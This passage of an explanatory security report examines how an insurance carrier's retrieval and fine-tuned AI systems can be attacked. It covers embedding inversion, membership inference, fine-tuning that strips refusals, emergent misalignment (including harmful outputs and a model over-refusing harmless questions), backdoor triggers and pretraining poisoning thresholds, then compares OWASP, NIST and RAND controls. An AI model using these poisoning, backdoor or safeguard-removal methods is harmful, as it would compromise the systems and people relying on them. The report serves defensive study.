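The third approach searches everything and then removes forbidden chunks. It is the easiest to build, but the database has already released the forbidden text by the time the filter runs, and a single bug in the filter can pass that text to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this approach insufficient on its own.

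Filtering after the search can also leave the assistant with nothing to answer from, even if the store holds a useful document that the user may read. Suppose a handler may read 5 per cent of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance. If the search returns ten chunks, the chance that the handler may read none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. This problem rarely arises for a manager who may read nearly everything, and filtering afterwards may then take less computation.

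Databases can also enforce permissions themselves through row-level security, which attaches the rule to each record so that a programmer can't forget to apply it. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which this reduced leaks between customers from two in 1,000 queries (0.2 per cent) to none, a difference that could easily be chance. The better argument for row-level security is that a fixed rule in the database applies to every query, provided that the permissions are correct.

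The carrier should therefore filter documents by permission before the search, keep its most sensitive contracts in a separate store, and check the results again before they reach the model. These steps don't stop poisoning, because the handler is allowed to read the claimant's email even if it is poisoned. Permissions didn't stop EchoLeak for the same reason.

### What permitted users can still extract

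A user can often make an assistant repeat its documents by naming a topic, which steers the search, and then asking for the retrieved text word for word. By repeating this with enough topics, the user can copy much of the store. If system C has 50,000 chunks and shows five per answer, copying them all takes at least 10,000 questions. With a limit of 200 questions a day, this would take at least 50 days, which gives the carrier time to notice.

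Permission checks don't help here, because the user is allowed to retrieve each chunk. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of subscribers who may search a licensed collection but may not receive whole copyrighted chapters. The operator therefore has to check the answers as well as the user's permissions. A filter for long verbatim passages catches the simplest copying, but a user could get around it by asking for a translation.

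Someone may also just want to find out whether a particular document is in the store, which is a form of membership inference. For example, a person with a copy of a complaint could test whether the carrier received it by removing ten words and asking the assistant to fill the gaps. If a model without the complaint would guess each word correctly 30 per cent of the time, it would get eight or more right about once in 630 attempts. Eight correct words would therefore be strong evidence that the complaint is in the store. Only staff can question system C, so an outsider would first need an account, but this barrier would not exist for an assistant open to customers.

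### Rebuilding text from embeddings

A company that lets an outside service store its embeddings can expose the text they were made from, even if it keeps the text itself on its own systems. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John X. Morris and colleagues trained a model to turn embeddings back into text, and it recovered full names from clinical notes.

The method repeatedly corrects a guess at the original text. Let *e* be the stolen embedding. The model first guesses a text, and the attacker runs the guess through the same embedding software to get *ê*. The model then uses *e*, *ê* and the difference *e* − *ê* to write a better guess. Each round moves the guess's embedding closer to the stolen one.

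This requires a separately trained model for each type of embedding and many queries to the embedding software. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces a method that needs fewer queries and no separate training. It recovers the main meaning of a text, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to know what a contract is about. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal* (2026) builds on the original code to test commercial embedding models.

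*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) examines one possible defence, adding random noise to the embeddings. The noise can also make the search less accurate. In the two-number example, the water-damage clause lies about 14 degrees from the question and the old email about 16 degrees, so noise that turned either vector by a little over two degrees could swap their ranking.

Another approach disguises the vectors without changing their similarities. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that apply a secret rotation *R* to all embeddings under the same access policy. Since (*Rq*) · (*Rd*) = *q · d*, the search gives the same results. But an attacker who knows the texts behind enough of the stored vectors can calculate their original embeddings and solve for *R*. For embeddings of *n* numbers, *n* independent pairs of original and rotated embeddings are enough.

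Morris and colleagues recommend treating embeddings with the same care as the original text. Many RAG systems store each chunk's text beside its embedding, so a thief who gets the database can read the text directly. The database therefore needs a password, encryption and a private network, and any copy of the embeddings needs the same protection.

### Controls at each stage

OWASP's five stages show where the carrier can apply each control.

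| Stage | Control for system C | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Label documents by the route they arrived through; restrict who can add or change contracts | An authorised employee adds a false document |
| Indexing | Copy access rights to every chunk; protect embeddings like text; delete chunks when the original is deleted | Rights change before the labels do |
| Retrieval | Search only what the user may read; search contracts and emails separately; use keywords and a reranker | An attacker writes a text that passes both rankings |
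| Augmentation | Check permissions again; label each passage; limit the number of outside passages | One persuasive passage misleads the model |
| Generation | Show the original clause beside the answer; limit long quotations; log which chunks the model received | The handler doesn't read the clause |

The log in the last row also provides the quickest way to repair a poisoned store. When a handler reports a wrong answer, the carrier can look up the chunks used in it, delete the false one and find every other answer that used that chunk.

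The carrier can test its permissions with a fake contract that names an invented customer, sets an unusual compensation limit of $7,341 and is restricted to one manager. A tester then uses an account without access to the contract to ask about that customer in many different ways. If the figure appears, the search is not enforcing permissions. The carrier should repeat the test after the manager loses access, because a system that checks permissions correctly may still be using old ones.

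## What fine-tuning changes in a model's security

The carrier can delete a false email from system C's document store, but it can't delete the effect of a fine-tuning example in the same way, because training spreads that effect over the model's weights. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety behaviour that the original developer trained into the model, even when every new example is harmless.

### How a few updates weaken refusals

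Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes such a model supplies examples, each with a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer it wants, *a*. Training then looks for a change Δ*θ* to the weights *θ* that minimises

−Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; *θ* + Δ*θ*).

Each fine-tuning update makes the answers in the training examples more probable. The training objective rewards the model for keeping its old refusals only if some of those examples contain refusals.

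Fine-tuning can quickly make a model less likely to refuse requests, as a toy example illustrates. Suppose the model starts its reply with either a refusal or an answer, and the score for refusing is higher by *g*. The probability of a refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)), which is 98 per cent when *g* is 4. If each of five updates lowers *g* by 1, the probability falls to 27 per cent. The same weights help set *g* for many different requests, so training on ten requests can change the model's responses to hundreds.

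Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) showed this on two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

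| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

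Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 and those of Llama-2 in five updates. The results for Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary instruction datasets, matter more to the carrier because it does not want to remove safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Larger update steps and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further.

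The carrier would need its own tests of whether a model ignores commands in a claimant's email and avoids revealing one claimant's details to another, because the 330 instructions didn't test either.

### Narrow training and unrelated behaviour

In a policy brief, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, interpreted the 2023 experiments as showing that fine-tuning broadly removes safeguards and reveals existing behaviour without adding anything new. Jan Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or advocated eradicating humanity.

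Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one fine-tuned on medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent for the medical model, 34.5 per cent for the financial model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model.

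Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 13 datasets and eight open-weight models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The shift is measured as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models' sizes didn't explain the differences. Models tuned on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers were the likely cause.

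The Qwen result may make that model look better than it is, because the tuning method applied to only part of its unusual structure. Ministral's score may be too high because tuning also made it less capable, so some of its bad answers could be plain mistakes. Each combination had only one training run.

Fine-tuning can also change specific behaviours in a model whose overall score is low. Models tuned on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, but their shift towards discrimination was 0.18. Gemma-4-31B had a low average but a shift of 0.425 on deception.

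How far the effect spreads seems to depend on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the untuned model's internal representations of test prompts with its average representation of the training prompts, using the same cosine measure as system C's search. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew). When they kept the content but changed its format, for example from advice to program code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

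*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment may come partly from quirks of the datasets and tests. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but small changes to the data altered the result. If the argument is right, the effect is weaker evidence about a model's "character" than some headlines suggested. The carrier still has a problem, because it can't predict from reading its claims files which quirks will matter. Genuine claims decisions are much less extreme than deliberately bad medical advice, so a severe case seems unlikely. I would worry more about a set of decisions that misled claimants about their rights.

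### What fine-tuning services check

A vendor that offers fine-tuning can check the customer's data before training and the model afterwards. Microsoft's Azure cloud does both, according to its documentation. A fine-tuning job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity, and Azure tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

Customers' posts suggest that OpenAI does the same. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file for breaking OpenAI's usage policies. The customer says the same file worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's moderation model flagged none of it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset passed once and later failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These complaints are unverified, but they are a reason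 not to plan a launch around passing the check the first time.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing users can still start jobs for some months, and their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. If the carrier wanted a fine-tuned model for system A now, it would have to use another vendor or an open-weight model.

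There is little recent evidence on how well vendors' fine-tuning checks work. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the answers, and the fine-tuning service's own check stopped none of them. *TrojanPraise* (2026) describes an attack hidden behind harmless-looking training data that sometimes worked on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 through commercial fine-tuning services, despite the vendors' filters. Both models are old, so the result doesn't measure today's screening, but it does mean that a vendor's approval is weak evidence that a tuned model is safe.

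### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find than a general loss of safety, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three "magic words", plus 100 refusals without them. On a safety test, the tuned model gave the most harmful kind of answer 4.2 per cent of the time without the magic words, close to the 1.8 per cent measured before tuning, and 63.3 per cent of the time with them.

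An attacker can also plant a backdoor much earlier, in the web text used to train the base model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that this requires a fixed share of the text, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. The researchers were from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

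Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

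Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern in separate experiments. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests if they ended with the trigger. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, with *b* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*).

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives 80 per cent for a dataset of 1,000 and 76 per cent for one of 100,000, so adding 99,000 clean examples would hardly help. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

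It is easy to read too much into the figure of 250. Anthropic says that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later training can weaken a backdoor. In the German test, about 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a real defender wouldn't.

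*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that survived the usual later stages of training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. But that experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the original training data. The same share of the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model would be 260 million tokens, roughly 620 times as many as their 250 documents contained. Neither experiment shows that 250 documents could put a lasting backdoor in a finished commercial assistant.

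The carrier can do little about a base model's training data, but it chooses the claims used for fine-tuning. If it trains on 10,000 past claims, 60 poisoned ones would be 0.6 per cent. A claimant is in a weaker position than the attackers in these experiments, who wrote both the questions and the answers, because the carrier's staff write the answers. A fraudster could file dozens of small, genuine claims that all contain the same odd phrase, hoping the model learns to link the phrase with approval. None of these experiments tested that, and it would be slow. An employee who can edit the training file is the more serious threat.

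### Memorised records

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the training answers, so it can memorise parts of them word for word. Suppose a claims handler's reply in an old claim contains an eight-digit bank account number. A model that was not trained on the number has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 90 per cent, the chance of producing the whole number is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Memorisation is more likely if the number appears in many examples or if training repeats the same data many times.

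A user could then type the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Someone who stole the weights could make as many attempts as they liked.

The best protection is to remove such details before training. The carrier should also remove duplicate records. To check for memorisation, it can add an invented claimant with a random account number to the training data. After tuning, the carrier compares the probability the model assigns to this number with those it assigns to 9,999 other random numbers. If the model has not memorised the planted number, that number has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking first. The carrier should plant several such claimants, since a model may memorise one record and not another.

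Retrieval handles confidential facts better than fine-tuning does. If a claimant asks the carrier to erase a file, the carrier can delete the document, its chunks and their embeddings. To remove the same file from the weights with confidence, it would have to tune the base model again without that file. The document store can also give different staff access to different contracts, as long as the search enforces permissions. The weights are the same for every user and don't record which department may know which fact. The carrier could tune a separate model for each department, but then it would have to test and protect all of them.

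System C should therefore get its facts from documents and use fine-tuning for features such as the format and tone of a claims letter. A hundred well-chosen letters with invented names may be enough, and a model fine-tuned on them would have very little in its training data for an attacker to steal.

### Retrieval can also weaken refusals

Retrieval can make a model less safe even without the poisoned documents described in the last section. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

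Harmful documents explain only a small part of that rise. Of the sets of paragraphs that the search returned, 94.7 per cent were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9 per cent of questions with safe paragraphs and 31.5 per cent with unsafe ones, which adds up to

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 9.2%.

If the researchers had removed every unsafe paragraph, the rate would have been about 7.9 per cent, still 26 times the rate without retrieval.

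In some cases, the model used harmless information to give harmful advice. For example, it used a text about police GPS trackers to suggest ways to evade pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to requests to summarise sources because it rarely resembles them. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

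The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe, while Zephyr, which was already unsafe, hardly changed. Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions, so its apparent safety came partly from being bad at the task. Retrieval also made one kind of attack harder, as hostile prompts that the researchers had optimised against a model without retrieval often failed once documents were in the input.

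All 11 models are now old, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same kind of system. The older result still shows that a safe model and a safe document collection don't guarantee a safe system, so the carrier has to test them together. System C's model is also fine-tuned. An and colleagues didn't study fine-tuned models, and Qi and colleagues didn't test retrieval, so the combined effect of fine-tuning and retrieval can't be found by adding their results.

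### Downloaded models and inference servers

Running its own model protects the carrier from a vendor's sudden withdrawal, but the carrier must then do security work that the vendor would have done, starting with the model file. Many older files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file, so a malicious file could steal passwords before anyone uses the model. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain data, so opening the file doesn't run any code from it, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. Some models also need extra code, and the carrier should either review that code or choose another model.

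An inference server is the software that loads the weights and answers requests. It can have the same flaws as any web server. If system C's server were open to the internet without a password, strangers could use it for free, as they do with stolen API keys. A flaw that let them run commands would also expose the weights and every contract sent in a prompt. Pillar Security's decoys showed that attackers look for exposed AI services. The carrier should allow connections only from the claims application, block the server from opening connections to the internet, and install security updates promptly.

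Hugging Face, which was breached in July 2026, hosts a large share of the open-weight models that companies download. An intruder who could replace files there might reach thousands of organisations. The breach alone doesn't show whether anyone altered a model. Finding out would require comparing the files with copies or hashes from before the breach.

The carrier can make this comparison for its own base model if it recorded the hash when it first downloaded the file. A hash on the download page is less useful, because an intruder who could replace the model might also be able to replace the hash. A signature from the model's developer is better if the developer keeps the signing key away from the download site. As with signed camera updates, neither a hash nor a signature detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer released it.

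### Testing after every tuning run

A safety test of the base model is weak evidence of how safe the tuned model will be. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared three defences against harmful fine-tuning. Before tuning, all three defended models refused every harmful prompt. After tuning on poisoned data, one refused 50 per cent and another 20 per cent. When the researchers repeated the run that had produced the 20 per cent result, with identical settings, the model refused 40 per cent. The carrier should therefore test each tuned model it intends to use, even if it has already tuned a model on the same data.

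The more test prompts a model passes without a failure, the lower the failure rate that the test can rule out. If a model fails none of *N* independent tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate, *p*, is given by (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05. With 330 prompts, the limit is about 0.9 per cent, or one failure in 110 similar requests. To bring it below 0.1 per cent, the carrier would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

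The tests should cover all of system C, including the search, with some prompts that retrieve ordinary contracts and some that retrieve hostile emails. Running the same prompts on the untuned model shows how much the tuning changed. *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for auditing and repairing this kind of safety loss, so the carrier may not have to build everything itself.

Adding refusals to the training data reduces the damage but doesn't undo it. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000 refusals it was 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

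| Risk | Control for system C | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning weakens refusals | Include refusals in the training data; test after every run | The tests leave out a kind of request that matters |
| Narrow data changes other behaviour | Test subjects unrelated to claims, and score each behaviour separately | An average hides one bad result |
| Backdoor in the tuning data | Record who wrote each example; have a second person approve changes to the file | An insider plants a few dozen plausible examples |
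| Backdoor in the base model | Choose a known developer; keep payments under human approval | Tests don't include the trigger |
| Memorised records | Remove personal details and duplicates; plant invented records and test for them | Free text contains details that the filter missed |
| Retrieval makes answers less safe | Test the model and the search together | New documents change the result |
| Malicious or altered model file | Use safetensors; compare the hash with an independent record | The developer released a bad file |
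| Flaw in the inference server | Restrict connections; install updates quickly | An attacker uses the flaw before a repair exists |

The carrier should also keep the previous tuned model, along with its training data and test results. If a new version fails, staff can go back to the old one the same day and look for the cause afterwards. If the cause is a poisoned example that was also in the older data, the old model has the same problem, and the carrier would have to use the base model until it had cleaned the training data.

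## How OWASP, NIST and RAND match controls to systems

The carrier couldn't afford every control that might protect its three systems, and some would stop attacks that nobody has a reason to attempt. OWASP, NIST and RAND each have a method for narrowing the choice. OWASP asks questions about the system and uses the answers to rule threats in or out. NIST starts with a catalogue of controls that many organisations already use and adapts it for AI. RAND starts with the system's stage, from design to operation, and lists controls by how much risk they might remove.

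### OWASP's questions

OWASP first asks how an attacker could change the model's behaviour. The table follows OWASP's order.

| Question | What to consider |
|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | If yes, direct prompt injection, where an attacker can write to the model and its output could do harm; indirect prompt injection, where the system puts untrusted text into the prompt |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | If the supplier does, a model that somebody poisoned before delivery; if the organisation does, poisoned training data and tampering with the model during development |
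| Does the system add data to the model's input? | If yes, manipulation of that data, and theft of it if the system keeps it in a database |
| Who runs the model? | If the organisation does, tampering with the running model; if the supplier does, whether the supplier is trustworthy |
| Does the model classify things? | If yes, evasion |
| Can the model trigger actions? | If yes, greater harm from the threats above |
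| Can an action send data to an attacker, and can the model reach sensitive data? | If yes to both, data theft |

Some questions rule out far more controls than others. A company that buys a finished model doesn't have to guard a training environment, though it does have to check its supplier. But almost every application built on a language model has to protect its added data from manipulation, because OWASP counts a system prompt as added data.

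OWASP then asks what could leak. An organisation that trains a model on sensitive data, or whose system retrieves sensitive documents, has to consider leaks through the model's answers and from its development computers. If users' questions are sensitive, the organisation has to protect those too, including on the supplier's servers. If the model writes text for a web page, an attacker may be able to make it write malicious code that runs in the reader's browser. OWASP tells every organisation to guard against resource exhaustion, so no question covers it.

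A threat that applies in theory may not need treatment, so the next step is to ask what harm it would do. For example, an attack that reconstructs training records does little harm if the records aren't sensitive. For the same reason, OWASP considers indirect prompt injection theoretical for an assistant that can't send data out, if its owner is worried only about leaks.

An organisation that reads the questions too literally could rule out a real threat. OWASP's question about sending data applies only to models that trigger actions, and a company using Copilot before EchoLeak might have said that Copilot only displayed answers. OWASP warns in a note that a link or image in an answer can also carry data out. Similarly, OWASP applies its question about model theft to organisations that train their own model, so the carrier would rule out theft of the gate camera's model, even though a thief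 could use a copy to design a patch.

For retrieval systems, OWASP adds nine more questions, including what the system does when a component fails. If the permission check on a document store stops responding and the software searches without it, an attacker who can overload the check can read restricted documents. The safe design is to refuse to answer until the check works again, but the same attacker can then put the assistant out of service.

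Once an organisation has listed its risks, it can reduce each one with controls, transfer it (for example, through insurance), avoid it by changing its plans, or accept it. OWASP advises starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls. It also warns that many AI-specific controls are expensive and can make a model less accurate. Sometimes the cheapest choice is to leave out the AI component, which removes all its risks.

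### NIST's overlays

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53* is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access they need. A baseline is a ready-made set of controls for systems of a given importance. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. It can add controls, change their wording, recommend values for settings that the catalogue leaves open, or explain how a control applies.

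NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first AI overlay, for predictive systems, before a workshop in January. To build an overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) to controls in the catalogue, then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and adapts the selection to a use case.

The existing controls come from NIST's moderate baseline, which is for systems where a breach could do serious harm but not the severe or catastrophic harm of the highest category. NIST therefore assumes that organizations already have many controls in place. A small company that has never used the catalogue would get advice on adapting controls it doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was sensible and said it would revisit it.

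The outline includes 11 sample controls, among them least privilege, vulnerability scanning, monitoring and measures against data theft. NIST proposes extra explanation for all 11 and a recommended setting for one, vulnerability scanning, but doesn't change any of the basic requirements. For least privilege, NIST explains that models and data pipelines, as well as people, should have the minimum access rights.

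NIST lists another 48 controls that it might include. They range from automatic voltage control to differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that results reveal little about any one person.

NIST uses two business examples. In predictive maintenance, a model reads sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and creates repair orders. In recruitment, a model reads candidates' CVs, predicts who will succeed and does the first screening. The maintenance system uses the company's own data, while the recruitment system takes input from the public, so an applicant could write a CV to deceive it. Both examples cover models on the organisation's premises and models in a supplier's cloud.

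Neither example involves image recognition on a device. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes classification in its description of predictive AI, so the overlay should in principle apply to the carrier's gate cameras. But attackers can buy the same camera or unscrew one from a wall. A maintenance model in a server room doesn't face those risks, so the carrier would have to work them out without an example.

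### Schedule and renaming

NIST planned five reports. IR 8605 explains the method, and IR 8605A contains the overlay for predictive AI. IR 8605B is for generative AI, IR 8605C is for AI developers, and IR 8605D is for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026). It planned to release drafts of the others through 2026 and 2027, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

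NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, almost four months after the planned date for the first drafts. A company choosing controls now can use the outline for ideas but can't claim to follow a finished NIST overlay.

The October update also changed the project's name from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the project appears under both names. Despite the new name, the overlays also cover ordinary models, and the examples still include a program that predicts when a pump will fail.

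### RAND's phases and ranking

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published on 12 February, offers general guidance for any type of AI system. Its tool tailors that guidance to the user's answers, so two companies can receive different recommendations.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation. It sorts controls into 15 families, 11 of which appear in all four phases. An organisation therefore needs most kinds of control throughout, but how it applies them changes with the phase. Monitoring a running system for unusual behaviour is one exception because it starts at deployment.

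Within each phase, RAND orders the controls by how much risk they could remove. It calculated a weighted sum of threats from lists by OWASP and by BIML, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The simplest sum of this kind is

score = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ + …,

where each *w* is the weight of one threat, and *m* is 1 if the control helps against that threat and 0 if it doesn't.

A score like this favours broad controls. In its tables for models built into internal products, RAND lists regular auditing of the model's interface against 19 threats, and limiting the requests from each source against only three threats. With equal weights, those counts would be the scores, even though an audit may find an attack only after the damage, while a limit slows the attack from the start.

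The threat lists also overlap. RAND matches a central inventory of models to four threats, including "Model Theft" and "Model Stealing Attack", so the same danger could count twice. Well-chosen weights could correct for this, but *Securing the AI Lifecycle* doesn't give them. RAND describes its order as a starting point, because organisations face different threats and already have different controls.

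RAND's tables use threat names from the 2023 edition of OWASP's top ten for language models. The 2025 edition added weaknesses in embeddings and vector stores, so a company with a retrieval system should check for those separately.

### Does most failure start in the glue code?

RAND says that most real-world failures originate in orchestration, the "glue code" between a system's parts, rather than in the model. Its examples include steps that are unsafe in combination, memory that stores harmful or sensitive content, and missing safeguards. If RAND is right, a company should usually review its own code before it pays for a more robust model.

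RAND gives no citation, count or incident to support the claim. Its *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists the guide's main sources, most of which are frameworks, standards and advice. None of the descriptions in the appendix mentions a count of failures by cause.

Testing the claim would require a representative set of incidents and a rule for deciding where each one started. That rule would be hard to write. The EchoLeak attack, for example, needed a search that retrieved an outsider's email, a model that followed the instructions in it, a link filter with gaps and an approved address that could relay data. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether it started in the model or in the software around it.

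Well-known incidents support one part of the claim, that failures start outside the model, better than the other, that they start in orchestration code. The South Korean camera hackers guessed passwords, which RAND's own list puts under access and identity. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM and Ultralytics used the software supply chain, which RAND puts under deployment and hosting. None of these attackers had to deceive a model, but orchestration code wasn't the main cause of the incidents either.

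These cases are too few to disprove RAND's claim. Reported incidents may also undercount attacks on models, because such attacks can leave little evidence. If a patch fooled the gate camera, for example, the log might show only that one of the carrier's vans had arrived. For now, the claim is a reason to include glue code in a security review, but it doesn't justify checking that code before passwords and software packages.

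### Familiar controls and architectural differences

NIST says that organisations can manage AI risks with methods similar to those used for any software. RAND stresses that a system's architecture determines which attacks it attracts and which safeguards it needs. A company that relied only on NIST's statement might conclude that its existing security programme is enough, while one that relied only on RAND's might design its security from scratch for every system.

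The two positions overlap. NIST also says that organisations can modify controls for unique risks, and it plans separate overlays for different types of AI. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* says that systems for images, sound and text benefit from the same foundational controls. For high-risk systems, RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a common baseline with modifications for each architecture, which is roughly how a NIST overlay works.

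OWASP helps reconcile them by noting that most of the controls are familiar security measures unless an organisation trains its own model. A company that uses a vendor's API mainly has to protect its keys, limit its spending and check its supplier, so NIST's description fits it well. A company that fine-tunes a model also has to look for poisoned examples and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, two tasks with no close equivalent in ordinary software.

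The same control can also require very different work in different systems. NIST lists input validation as a possible control for predictive AI. A few lines of code can reject every impossible date in a web form, but no known check can reject every adversarial photograph of a van or every hostile email. A company could therefore mark input validation as complete for all three inputs and be well protected only on the date field. RAND's emphasis on architecture is useful here. For the overlays to be more than a familiar checklist, NIST's extra explanations will have to address this difference.

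The methods also suit different organisations. RAND includes basic measures such as firewalls, staff training and two-factor authentication, which help a company that has no security programme. NIST's overlays will suit an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 and wants to extend it to AI. OWASP concentrates on threats to AI-specific parts, such as training data, and leaves the rest to other guides. OWASP's questions are the quickest way to find out which attacks matter, and a company can then look for controls in any of the three methods.

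### Duties by role in the UK code

A control doesn't help if the customer and the supplier each expect the other to apply it. OWASP therefore advises organisations to get evidence that suppliers are applying the controls they are responsible for. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt AI models and systems, system operators deploy them in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. The code also defines end-users and "affected entities", such as people affected by an AI decision who never use the system.

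The code has 13 principles, which range from staff awareness to the disposal of old data and models, and its provisions name the roles responsible. For example, developers are expected to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them, and system operators are expected to log what the system and its users do. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* accompanies the code.

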